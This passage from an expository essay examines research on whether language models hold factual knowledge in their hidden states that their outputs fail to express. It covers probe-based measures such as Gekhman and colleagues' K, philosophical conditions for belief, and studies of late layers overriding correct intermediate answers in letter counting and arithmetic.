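| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Output probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" and ranks "Volvo Buses" above none, giving three correct pairs. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and ties it with "BMW Group", and it ranks "Volvo" above two, giving five correct pairs. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K and K* are both 1.

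The probe scores every candidate below 0.5, so as a true-or-false test it would classify even the correct answers as false. It also scores "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group". Neither fact affects K, which depends only on the order of the scores. The example is weaker evidence of knowledge than its perfect score suggests, because a method that ranked answers containing "Volvo" above the others would also get all eight pairs right.

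### Results for three models

Gekhman and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions were about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician. Each question has a single answer that is hard to guess.

For each question, they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 random samples, and another language model marked each distinct answer right or wrong. For 64% of questions, the dataset's own answer wasn't among the samples, so they added it to the candidates.

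They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. The greedy answer served as the correct example. For the incorrect one, they sampled at a temperature of 2 until the model made a mistake. They used only questions the model could answer because they wanted the probe to learn to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, not just easy questions from hard ones.

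The probe gave a higher average K than all three external methods (output probability, output probability adjusted for answer length, and P(True)) in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average gap was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These gaps are relative, so a 40% gap does not mean that 40% of the model's facts were hidden. If the best external method had a K of 0.50, for example, the probe's K would be 0.70.

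If the probe ranks answers better, it should also help choose among a model's samples. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models.

| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most common of the 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Sample with the highest output probability | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |
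| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

The probe's gain over greedy decoding is only 2.5 percentage points (12% in relative terms), and choosing by output probability achieves nearly half of that gain. The comparison leaves out P(True), the best external method in every setting. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least from the probe, at 4%, while Llama had the smallest gap and gained 15%. A higher K means better ranking across all pairs of correct and incorrect answers, which doesn't necessarily put a correct answer at the top.

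### Answers ranked first but never sampled

For 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. But for about 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. Gekhman and colleagues also applied stricter conditions, which 7.2% of questions met: no sample was correct in any wording, the dataset's answer had an output probability below 1%, and K* was 1. They compare these cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

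Finding these answers by sampling more would take a lot of compute. An answer with a probability of 0.3% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, so most of the missing answers are probably less likely than that.

Luck can't explain many of these cases either. The marking covered about 315,000 answers to the spouse questions, or more than 200 candidates per question, so a random order would put the one correct answer first less than 1% of the time.

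A more serious worry is that the added answer was the only candidate taken from the dataset rather than generated by the model. The correct examples in the probe's training also matched the dataset's answers, whereas the incorrect ones came from high-temperature sampling, which tends to produce odd text. The probe may therefore have learned to favour neat names in the dataset's style. Adding wrong answers from the same dataset, such as other people's spouses, would test this. A single marking error can also change K* from 1 to 0.

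### Producing an answer and verifying one

Gekhman and colleagues also found a gap between the external methods. P(True) ranked answers better than output probability did, so the models could often verify an answer that they were unlikely to produce. Because P(True) is an external method, knowledge that it detects doesn't count as hidden under their definition. This may be true of some of the answers that the models never sampled, and a user could get the model to confirm those by asking if they are correct.

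In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them after each round of training. The models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

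Larger models show the gap too. For basketball games played in 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If the two judgements are independent, GPT-5.4 would accept only the right score in 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88) when asked about each separately, only the wrong one in 2%, both in 10% and neither in 18%. A model that replied at random would accept only the right score 25% of the time.

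Accepting a correct answer is weaker evidence of knowledge than ranking it first. When Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to an invented fact and trained models on the new version, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and the new. Similarly, when frontier models were tested on the American music charts, they were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in question a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. K would show this confusion if the outdated answer scored as high as the current one.

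### Would better external measures close the gap?

The definition of K averages over all phrasings of a question, but Gekhman and colleagues used only one to save computation. Gemma might answer correctly if asked who made the Volvo B58 *bus*, since the extra word rules out the engine. Testing more phrasings could raise or lower both the internal and external scores, so it isn't clear how the gap would change.

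The comparison also favours the probe, which is trained on 2,000 questions with correct and incorrect answers, while the external methods get no training. A fairer test would use the same examples to train a classifier on only the three external scores, or include some of those examples in the P(True) prompt. Labelled examples might help the external methods considerably, because *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that the output margin already contained most of what a probe could detect in a yes-or-no logic task.

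Other external methods might also find more knowledge. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) restricts a model's output to valid answers from a database. With this restriction, a model that had said the Washington Square Arch is made of "marble" gave the expected answer, "Tuckahoe marble". Part of the improvement comes from avoiding strict marking, which Gekhman and colleagues had already reduced by using a language model to mark answers. The restriction also rules out many wrong answers, which helps a model that is partly guessing.

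Two other studies support the idea that hidden states contain more than the output shows. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) used trivia questions that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly. A method that used the hidden states picked a correct answer 71% of the time, compared with 56% for choosing the most consistent answer across samples, 54% for a method that used only the text, and 42% for chance. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that probes identified the right option more often than the models chose it. In both studies, a stronger method without access to the hidden states might have done as well.

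### Does the signal come from the model's own knowledge?

A probe may also pick up cues that have little to do with what the model knows. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions to logical arguments and tried to predict which were correct. For a model with 4 billion parameters, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot from the text alone. Short names offer fewer such cues, but they can still look odd, as when a model answers a question about a company with "BMW engines".

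*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), which studied 12 models with up to 70 billion parameters, found that some of the truthfulness signal comes from the answer even without its question. However, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that wrong answers based on a learned association look much like correct ones in the hidden states. "BMW" for the B58 would be such an error.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. Across all the questions, the other model's states usually worked about as well. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe using the other model's states could do well by detecting whether that model knew the answer. On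 factual questions where only one of the two models was right, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5%, but they had no advantage on maths problems.

These probes predicted success from the question alone and didn't rank answers, so the result doesn't directly contradict *Inside-Out*. But the same control would be useful there. If Llama's hidden states ranked the candidate answers to Gemma's questions as well as Gemma's own did, the probe's success would be weaker evidence of anything specific to Gemma.

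### Larger models and rarer facts

Gekhman and colleagues limited *Inside-Out* to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters because sampling and scoring so many answers takes a lot of compute. Studies of larger models have tested related claims without measuring K.

The evidence least favourable to the idea that models know more than they express comes from Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. They tested five models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. They classed a fact as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the answers were right. Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of facts were unknown, and for 91% to 98% of these, the right answer never appeared. Aijaz and colleagues conclude that the models mostly lack the facts, and don't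 know much that they fail to express.

Eight samples are too few to establish this. An answer with a 5% probability on each try would be missing from all eight about two thirds of the time. The most striking cases in *Inside-Out* involved answers missing from 1,000 samples. To test for hidden knowledge, Aijaz and colleagues would have to add the right answer to the sampled ones and see how the model ranks it. Their probe separated known from unknown facts with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.95, but it predicted only whether a model could answer, not which answer was right.

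Experiments with thinking suggest otherwise. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B up to 100 tries at each question, with thinking either on or off. One of their two question sets used the same four relations as *Inside-Out*. Thinking raised the share of questions the models got right at least once, and the advantage often grew with the number of tries. Qwen's share nearly doubled on the other set. Questions that required several steps or explicit reasoning didn't benefit more than simple ones, which fits the view of Calderon and colleagues that thinking mainly aids recall. More varied guesses may explain some of the gain, but they are unlikely to produce many correct names of spouses or authors.

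## When information inside a model counts as its knowledge

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, while a probe on its hidden states ranks "Canberra" above every other city. Anyone who concludes that the model knows the capital after all is relying on an argument like this:

1. A probe can decode the correct answer from the model's hidden state.
2. If a probe can decode something from the hidden state, the model represents it.
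3. If the model represents the correct answer, it knows the answer.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true.

### What a probe may have learned

A probe outputs a number, and researchers decide what that number measures by checking how well it fits their labels. If the right answers in a dataset are shorter, more common or more neatly worded than the wrong ones, a probe for length, frequency or style will also fit the labels. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that some other properties are very hard to separate from truth. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and the true ones among these are also the ones that most Westerners believe and that anyone can easily verify online.

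In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell provided some of the early evidence for truth probes by training a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states. Many of their false statements were absurd, such as that zebras fly or that hydrogen has the atomic number 34. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced the result and made the test harder in two ways.

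They first replaced the random falsehoods with ones that the model rated about as probable as the truth. With Llama 2 7B, the probe's best average accuracy fell from 83% to 74%, or to 77% if the probe was also trained on plausible falsehoods. The false statements were often more probable than the true ones, so the probe can't have been detecting only plausibility.

The researchers then tested probes on the models' own answers. They asked each trivia question ten times and kept the questions that a model got right about half the time. Each question therefore supplied both true and false examples, so a probe could not improve its accuracy by recognising hard questions. The probes' accuracy fell to between 55% and 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

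The hidden states may still have contained the information. Both models are old and small, and questions that a model gets right half the time may concern facts it has barely stored. Servedio and colleagues also read the last token of each statement, whereas Orgad and colleagues got their best results from the tokens that contain the answer. But a probe that scores 83% on statements about flying zebras may be of little use for catching a model's real mistakes.

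### Control tasks and unseen facts

A probe can also learn the task from its labels, in which case the knowledge is in the probe. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. They gave every word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels follow no rule, a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

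To check a probe for correctness, a researcher could label each city "right" or "wrong" at random and test the probe on new questions about the same cities. If the probe scores 92% on the real labels and 88% on the random ones, it can memorise almost anything, so the 92% means little. If it scores 55% on the random ones, memorising is a poor explanation for the 92%. The control can't detect a probe that relies on style, because style follows a rule and the random labels don't.

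Testing a probe on facts absent from its training data is a more direct safeguard against memorising. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) shows how much this can matter, using a task where the label depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database. For the Qwen model, a classifier that used only which identifier was involved, and no hidden states, reached an AUC of 0.98.

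Accurate predictions on unseen examples don't show that a language model knows the facts if those facts follow a pattern. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen labelled examples often estimates economic statistics better than the language model's own text does, and concludes that models "know more than they say". But suppose the hidden state for a county contains its region, population and main industry. The linear model could learn from thirty labelled counties how these relate to unemployment, then produce good estimates for other counties that the language model had never stored or computed.

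One of the paper's results counts against that explanation. After learning from other statistics, the method could also beat the text output on a statistic for which it had no labelled examples. This is better evidence that the estimate came from the language model, although related statistics such as income and poverty are correlated, so learning to estimate one partly teaches the method to estimate the other.

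### How well the output is measured

The first premise is only that the information can be decoded. A claim of *hidden* knowledge also requires the probe to find something that the output doesn't show, so it depends on how well researchers have measured the output. A probe's large advantage over a weak measure of the output may shrink or disappear against a stronger one.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 multiple-choice questions to compute the average difference between a model's hidden states for right and wrong answers, about two thirds of the way through the network. They then scored new answers by how far their hidden states pointed in the direction of that difference. On school science questions, this raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 48% to 80%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy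 from 29% to 80%. They concluded that a model's internal state contains more information about correctness than its output reflects.

The lower figures came from scoring each option by the probability of its text after the question, adjusted for length. This is a weak way to find out which option a model favours, because the options never appear together in the prompt and a correct option can score badly just because the model gives a different wording of it a higher probability. Another common method lists the options with letters and compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D".

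If the models did as well with this method as with the direction, the result would no longer be evidence of hidden knowledge. The comparison would somewhat favour the output, because the direction was applied to hidden states from prompts that showed only one option at a time. A fairer comparison would take the hidden states from prompts with lettered options too.

The direction did not improve accuracy when Armstrong and colleagues used it to choose among five answers that a model had written itself. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for greedy decoding and 46.7% for choosing a correct answer whenever there was one. The directions for different benchmarks were also close to perpendicular in most models. Armstrong and colleagues took this to mean that models have several separate notions of correctness, but it would also happen if each direction reflected how one benchmark's wrong answers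 are written.

In other comparisons with the output, hidden states often add information, but much less than a probe's raw score suggests. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60% of the probe signal across 14 models, and that measures based on the output couldn't recover the rest. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, adding hidden states to a detector that used only the output raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions, but by less than 0.005 on the task with identifiers.

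### Is the signal about the model or about the question?

A probe that predicts a model's success may only be detecting that the question is easy. Ashuach and colleagues compared probes trained on a model's own hidden states with probes trained on other models' hidden states, and the results suggest that question difficulty is a large part of the signal. Over all the factual questions, only Gemma-2-9B's own states had a real advantage in predicting its success, of about 0.02 in AUC. Its states were usually also the best at predicting the other models' success, so they may contain more information about the questions.

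On factual questions that only one of two models answered correctly, the advantage that remained appeared in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but it was small. Ashuach and colleagues report it as about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect score, and the difference in AUC was between 0.015 and 0.034. The advantage first appeared about a third of the way through the network and grew in later layers, as one would expect if it came from recalling facts.

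Choosing these questions also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, which could inflate the gap. If that probe has learned to detect when its own model recalls something, its predictions will be wrong every time, because exactly one of the two models answers each of these questions correctly. But this explanation holds only if hidden states contain information specific to one model's recall, which is what Ashuach and colleagues set out to show.

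Most of the signal the probes detect isn't specific to the answer. When each question was replaced with a list of its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. A model may often succeed on questions mentioning Australia because the subject is familiar, and a probe can detect that familiarity even if the model's activations contain no information about the answer "Canberra".

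### From decodable to represented

If a probe passes all these checks, then under the second premise the model represents whatever the probe decodes. Arithmetic shows why this is too generous. The text "48 + 37" determines the answer, 85, so a decoder that can add will find 85 in the text, in the first layer, and in any later layer that preserves the two numbers, whether or not the model ever adds them. If being decodable were enough, the written problem would also represent its own answer.

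One solution is to limit the decoder. In 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues defined *usable information* as the information that a decoder from a restricted class can extract. For a label Y and a hidden state h, it is

I(h → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

A decoder's surprise on one example, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true label. H(Y) is the lowest average surprise that any permitted decoder can achieve without access to the hidden state, and H(Y | h) is the lowest with access to it.

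For example, let Y be whether a statement like "48 + 37 = 85" is true, with half of the statements true. Without the hidden state, a decoder can do no better than assign each label a probability of 50%, which gives a log loss of 1 bit. Suppose a linear decoder can do no better from the first layer, but can assign the true label a probability of 90% from layer 20. Its loss there is −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, so the usable information has risen from 0 to 0.85 bits. A decoder without limits gets the full 1 bit from either layer, because it can do the addition itself. Usable information can therefore measure work the model has done, which information in the ordinary sense can't, because processing never increases it.

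Unlike the answer to a sum, "Canberra" can't be worked out from the word "Australia" alone. If a probe has no outside knowledge, has never seen the fact in training and can't infer it from a pattern, the connection must come from the model. For arbitrary facts, then, testing on unseen cases largely prevents the probe from supplying the answer itself, as limiting the decoder does for sums.

Researchers usually limit themselves to linear decoders. Attention heads and MLPs also start by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so a later layer could read whatever a linear probe can, but it may not do so. Similarly, a forester can easily tell a tree's age from its rings, though no part of the tree uses that information.

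Many philosophers therefore hold that a signal must do more than carry information to count as a representation. The system must also use the signal, and it must be possible for the signal to be wrong. A thermostat's temperature reading meets both conditions. If someone holds a candle under the sensor in a cold room, the reading rises to 30 degrees and the heating stays off.

Suppose a probe classifies the statement that Sydney is Australia's capital as true. If the model then places the national parliament in Sydney, the model has represented something false. If it places the parliament in Canberra, the probe is wrong about what the model represents. A researcher who scores the probe only against an answer key can't distinguish these cases, and will count the model's false beliefs as the probe's mistakes.

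### Four conditions for belief

A model can represent "Canberra" without knowing that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Similarly, a model that has just processed a novel set in Sydney represents many details of the plot without treating them as facts. Most accounts of knowledge require belief, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for counting a representation as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

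- *Accuracy*: on subjects where the model should have true beliefs, most of the beliefs that researchers decode are true.
- *Coherence*: the beliefs stay the same when the wording changes, reverse when the statement is negated, and extend to combinations such as "Canberra is the capital and Sydney is the largest city".
- *Uniformity*: the same method of decoding works for cities, numbers and people.
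- *Use*: the model uses the representation to work out its output.

Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to explain why a model succeeds, but it isn't enough. Herrmann and Levinstein found this in earlier work on Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which were trained on statements like "Paris is the capital of France" but not on negated ones. On one set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the set included negations, even after they were trained on other negated statements. The probes had learned to detect something other than truth.

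Testing for coherence would have exposed this problem, and researchers can do it without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent believer can't hold that it is both. Coherence alone is too weak a test, though, because a representation of "most Westerners believe this" can be almost as consistent as a representation of "this is true".

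Current models do poorly on uniformity. Orgad and colleagues' probes worked mainly on the type of task they were trained on, and Armstrong and colleagues' directions for different benchmarks had little in common. If Herrmann and Levinstein are right, these results are reasons to doubt that the probes have found beliefs.

The condition of use is hard to meet for the most striking claims of hidden knowledge. An answer's absence from 1,000 samples is evidence both that it is well hidden and that its representation has little influence on what the model does. To satisfy the condition, researchers would have to find another setting where the representation does have an influence, such as when the model judges a proposed answer. The blocked model easily meets the condition because it uses "Canberra" to answer a differently worded question.

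### Is causally effective information enough?

Others think this asks for too much. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske defined knowledge as belief caused by the relevant information, without requiring the knower to have reasons. A defender of this approach can say that a model knows Australia's capital if its training gave it a state that carries the information and that state leads it to say "Canberra".

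On this view, uniformity doesn't matter. Herrmann and Levinstein look for a general marker of truth, something like an internal tag that the model attaches to sentences. A model might lack such a tag and still have a reliable connection from "Australia" to "Canberra" that later layers use when it is relevant. People's knowledge is also uneven. A child can know that Canberra is the capital and still get confused by a double negative, but few would say that the child has lost the knowledge.

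Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity partly for a practical reason. They want to measure what models believe about questions whose answers nobody can check, so they need a method that carries over from subjects where people can check the answers. Someone who only wants to know whether a model knows a single capital city needs uniformity less.

But a state can affect a model's output without being knowledge. The blocked model's tendency to say "Sydney" is also decodable and affects the output, yet it would be odd to call it knowledge. The lucky model has a state that carries "Canberra" and produces the right answer, but the state is there because of a pin in a map. Dretske's account excludes that case because the pin carried no information about the capital. So even on his view, researchers would need evidence about how a state got there, as well as evidence that it is decodable and affects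 the output.

Both sides agree that a model must use information for it to count as knowledge, but they disagree about how far that information must connect with everything else the model represents.

### Recalled, but not true

A probe for truth might also measure whether the model is recalling anything. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues divided wrong answers into two kinds. A model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace is drawing on a strong association with Obama, while one that gives Portland as an obscure person's birthplace may just be producing a plausible city.

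They told these apart by blocking attention to the person's name and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. A wrong answer counted as *associated* if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as *unassociated* otherwise. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table shows the AUC of several signals for separating correct answers from each kind of error.

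| Signal in Llama-3-8B | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probes detected errors well when the model had nothing to recall, but poorly when it had recalled the wrong thing. "Sydney" would probably be an error of the second kind, an associated error, so a probe like this might well accept it. Training showed the same pattern. After Llama was trained to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new ones. After the same training on associated errors, it refused only 33%.

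Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because they are defined as errors that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. Cheang and colleagues also treated every correct answer as recall, although some were surely guesses. Neither problem explains why the probes did so much better on one kind of error than on the other. An AUC of 0.69 is above chance, so the hidden states may also contain some information about truth, or about something correlated with it.

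### Knowing that an answer is wrong

A model might detect that "Sydney" is the wrong answer without being able to identify Australia's capital. If a question has only two options, rejecting the wrong one is enough to find the right one. With more options, ruling out one wrong answer still leaves several candidates.

Suppose a probe accepts right answers 90% of the time and rejects wrong ones 90% of the time, with independent errors. Given four candidates, it accepts only the right one 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Given 20, that falls to 12% (0.9²⁰), because it also accepts about two wrong answers on average. An open question has far more than 20 possible answers. A probe that detects errors very well can therefore be nearly useless for finding the answer, and evidence that a model "knows it is wrong" doesn't show that it knows the right answer.

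Predicting success before answering requires even less knowledge. A pupil who skipped the chapter on Australia can predict that they will fail a test on it. Ashuach and colleagues' probes read only the question, so they could succeed by detecting that the model is unfamiliar with the topic.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) explains why a model may represent whether it will refuse a question but not whether its answer is correct. The model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so its late hidden states must encode this. Correctness also depends on the world, and the model need not represent it. In the paper's experiments, hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise.

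### Tests that would justify "knows"

The tests below are ordered from weakest to strongest. *Inside-Out* largely meets the second test, though its wrong answers came from a different source than the added correct ones. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test another model's hidden states for comparison or intervene on the ones they probed.

| Test | What passing it makes unlikely |
|---|---|
| A probe separates right from wrong answers in new examples | The probe is guessing |
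| It does so for new facts, against plausible wrong answers to the same question from the same source | It relies on memorised answers, difficulty or style |
| It beats a probe on another model's states and, if the knowledge is supposed to be hidden, the best measure of the output | The signal comes from the question, or the output already shows it |
| Its readings survive paraphrase, negation and a change of subject | It reads something that matches truth in only one dataset |
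| Changing the state that it reads changes the answer in the predicted way | The information is there but the model doesn't use it |
| The same change also alters answers to related questions, such as where the parliament sits | The state only triggers a particular word |
| When researchers retrain the model with the fact changed in reliable sources but not in unreliable ones, the answer changes too | The model is right by luck |

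The lucky model could pass every test except the last. That test is impractical for real capitals, but researchers can run it on small models with invented countries, where they write both the atlases and the novels. The test is unnecessary if knowledge is just true belief, but if knowledge excludes luck, we need the test or some other evidence of where the model got the fact.

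## Correct intermediate answers that later layers replace

In the blocked model, an invented example of late override, earlier layers put "Canberra" ahead, and then a late layer adds a large contribution towards "Sydney". Several studies report something similar in real models. Some use tasks such as counting letters or multiplying numbers, because researchers can generate thousands of questions and check the answers automatically.

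Suppose a model has to complete "The number of p's in apple is", and only "1" and "2" are plausible answers. By the middle layers, "2" has a score of 3.0 and "1" has a score of 2.0. For simplicity, assume these scores don't change until the last MLP, and ignore normalisation.

| | Logit of "2" | Logit of "1" | Margin of "2" over "1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the middle layers | 3.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
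| Added by the last MLP | +0.2 | +1.8 | −1.6 |
| Final score | 3.2 | 3.8 | −0.6 |

If the network had stopped at the middle layers, the correct answer, "2", would have had a probability of 73%. After the final layer, its probability is 35%, and greedy decoding outputs "1". The last MLP caused this change, even though it slightly raised the logit of "2".

A researcher who sees only the wrong answer, and a probe that finds the right count somewhere in the network, can't conclude that this is what happened. At least four causes look alike from outside:

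- *Lost on the way.* The stream at the word "apple" contains the count, but attention doesn't carry it to the last position, where the model produces its answer.
- *Outweighed.* The count reaches the last position, but a later layer adds more to "1", perhaps because 1 is the most common answer to such questions. The table shows a case of this kind.
- *Written against.* A later layer specifically lowers "2". If the last MLP had added −0.8 to "2" and +0.8 to "1", the final margin would also have been −0.6.
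- *A passing guess.* The model never worked out the count. "2" led in the middle layers for some other reason, and the logit lens makes it look like an answer.

A late override has occurred only if later layers boosted another answer past the right one or suppressed the right one. These two cases are easy to confuse because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A layer that lowers the logit of "2" may lower every other logit just as much, so it suppresses "2" only if that logit falls relative to the vocabulary as a whole.

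### Counting letters

Datta and colleagues make one of the most direct claims that later layers override correct answers. They gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most likely next token as the answer. The 10,000 prompts were split equally among correct counts of 1, 2 and 3. They tested Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and LLaMA 3 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, both before and after training to follow instructions.

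Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from random guessing, and around 40% for the instruction-trained versions. Before instruction training, Qwen and Gemma answered "1" to nearly everything, while LLaMA spread its answers almost evenly over the three counts.

The researchers then trained a separate linear probe for each letter of the alphabet and tested it on words absent from its training data. At the last token of the word, the probes predicted the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even when the model's own answer was wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes on single tokens were over 90% accurate in the first layers. But at the last token of the whole prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, accuracy stayed below 80% in every layer.

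Datta and colleagues studied the late layers by using the logit lens to track the gap between the probability of the model's final answer and that of the correct answer. They averaged the gap over about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. The table shows how many percentage points the last components added to it.

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-last layer | 4 | About 0 |
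| Attention in the last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| MLP in the last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

They conclude that the models often compute the right count, but a few late components then suppress it. Larger and instruction-trained versions showed much the same pattern.

The choice of prompts weakens this conclusion. When a model's answer is wrong, the gap must end above zero, because the model gave its most likely token. If early layers give every count a probability near zero, the gap will tend to open wherever the model settles on an answer. The last layer of LLaMA-3.2-3B could be adding little more than noise and still seem to suppress the right count on prompts the model gets wrong and support it on prompts the model gets right. Qwen's last layers seem to favour "1" for almost any word, which helps when the right count is 1. That looks more like a fixed preference outweighing the right answer than a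 component suppressing it. Measuring the same components on correctly answered prompts would help settle this.

The gap can also widen when the right count was never ahead. In that case the late layers have only increased the wrong answer's lead.

The drop in probe accuracy between the word and the end of the prompt suggests that some of the information is lost on the way, and a late layer can't override information that doesn't reach it. The probes may also be counting the letters themselves from the word's spelling. Running the probe for "p" on prompts that ask about "l" would test this. If it worked equally well, the hidden state would contain the spelling of "apple" but not necessarily an answer to the question. The probes' 80% also isn't directly comparable with the models' 33%, because the probes had a different set of counts to choose from. For a letter such as "j", which few words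 contain twice, a probe may only have had to tell none from one.

Activation patching gave weak support. No attention layer restored more than about 5% of the margin, so the researchers found no clear route from the word to the answer. One late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B had a consistently negative effect, of 10% to 15%, which fits suppression. But they patched prompts where the model favoured the right count, and measured suppression on prompts where it answered wrongly.

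### Arithmetic results that a later layer breaks

Arithmetic is a clearer test because it has far more than three possible answers. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, used prompts such as "The result of 12 × 7 is". Language models represent numbers as combinations of sine waves, so the researchers designed a probe for that format and trained one at each layer of Llama 3.2 3B to predict the correct result.

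| | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 100% | 99.8% | 90.4% | 5.9% |
| Wrong answers for which the probe at some layer gave the right result | – | 56.8% | 26.3% | 94.4% |
| Right answers for which no layer's probe did | 1.4% | 0.03% | 26.1% | 5.9% |

The probe's estimate generally got closer to the correct result with each layer, but some layers made it worse. The fifth layer turned a correct result into an incorrect one in more than 10% of all divisions.

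The second row of the table counts a success at any layer, so it overstates how often the model had the answer. Counting a fact as known when the right answer appears once in many samples has the same problem. The 56.8% for subtraction is also based on very few errors, since the model got only 0.2% of subtractions wrong.

Removing layers is better evidence because it can't supply the model with the right result. For both multiplication and division, the researchers removed, one at a time, the three layers that most often turned a correct result into an incorrect one. In multiplication, one of the three removals helped, raising accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%. In division, all three helped, each eliminating between 27% and 64% of the errors, which would raise accuracy from 5.9% to between about 31% and 66%. Gains that large suggest that the model could do many of the divisions and that something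 in those layers interfered.

Štefánik and colleagues caution that probing the lower layers rarely reveals a correct result, so removing one of these layers may help for some reason other than stopping it from overwriting a finished result. The layers they name are also near the start of the network, so this failure differs from one in the last MLP.

In another experiment, the researchers took problems the model had answered wrongly and pushed their hidden states towards the pattern for the right number. This corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. But the researchers had to know the right number themselves, so the experiment shows that the later layers can use a correct result but doesn't show that the model had one.

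### False examples and misleading text

The idea that late layers can turn a correct answer into a wrong one predates these studies. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 labelled examples before asking them to classify a new text. The labels were all correct in some prompts and all wrong in a consistent way in others, so that, for instance, every positive review was labelled "negative".

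Using the logit lens, they found that accuracy developed similarly under both kinds of prompt until a "critical layer", after which it kept rising with true labels but fell with false ones. They called this *overthinking* and observed it in all 11 models they tested. They then switched off parts of the late layers. The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

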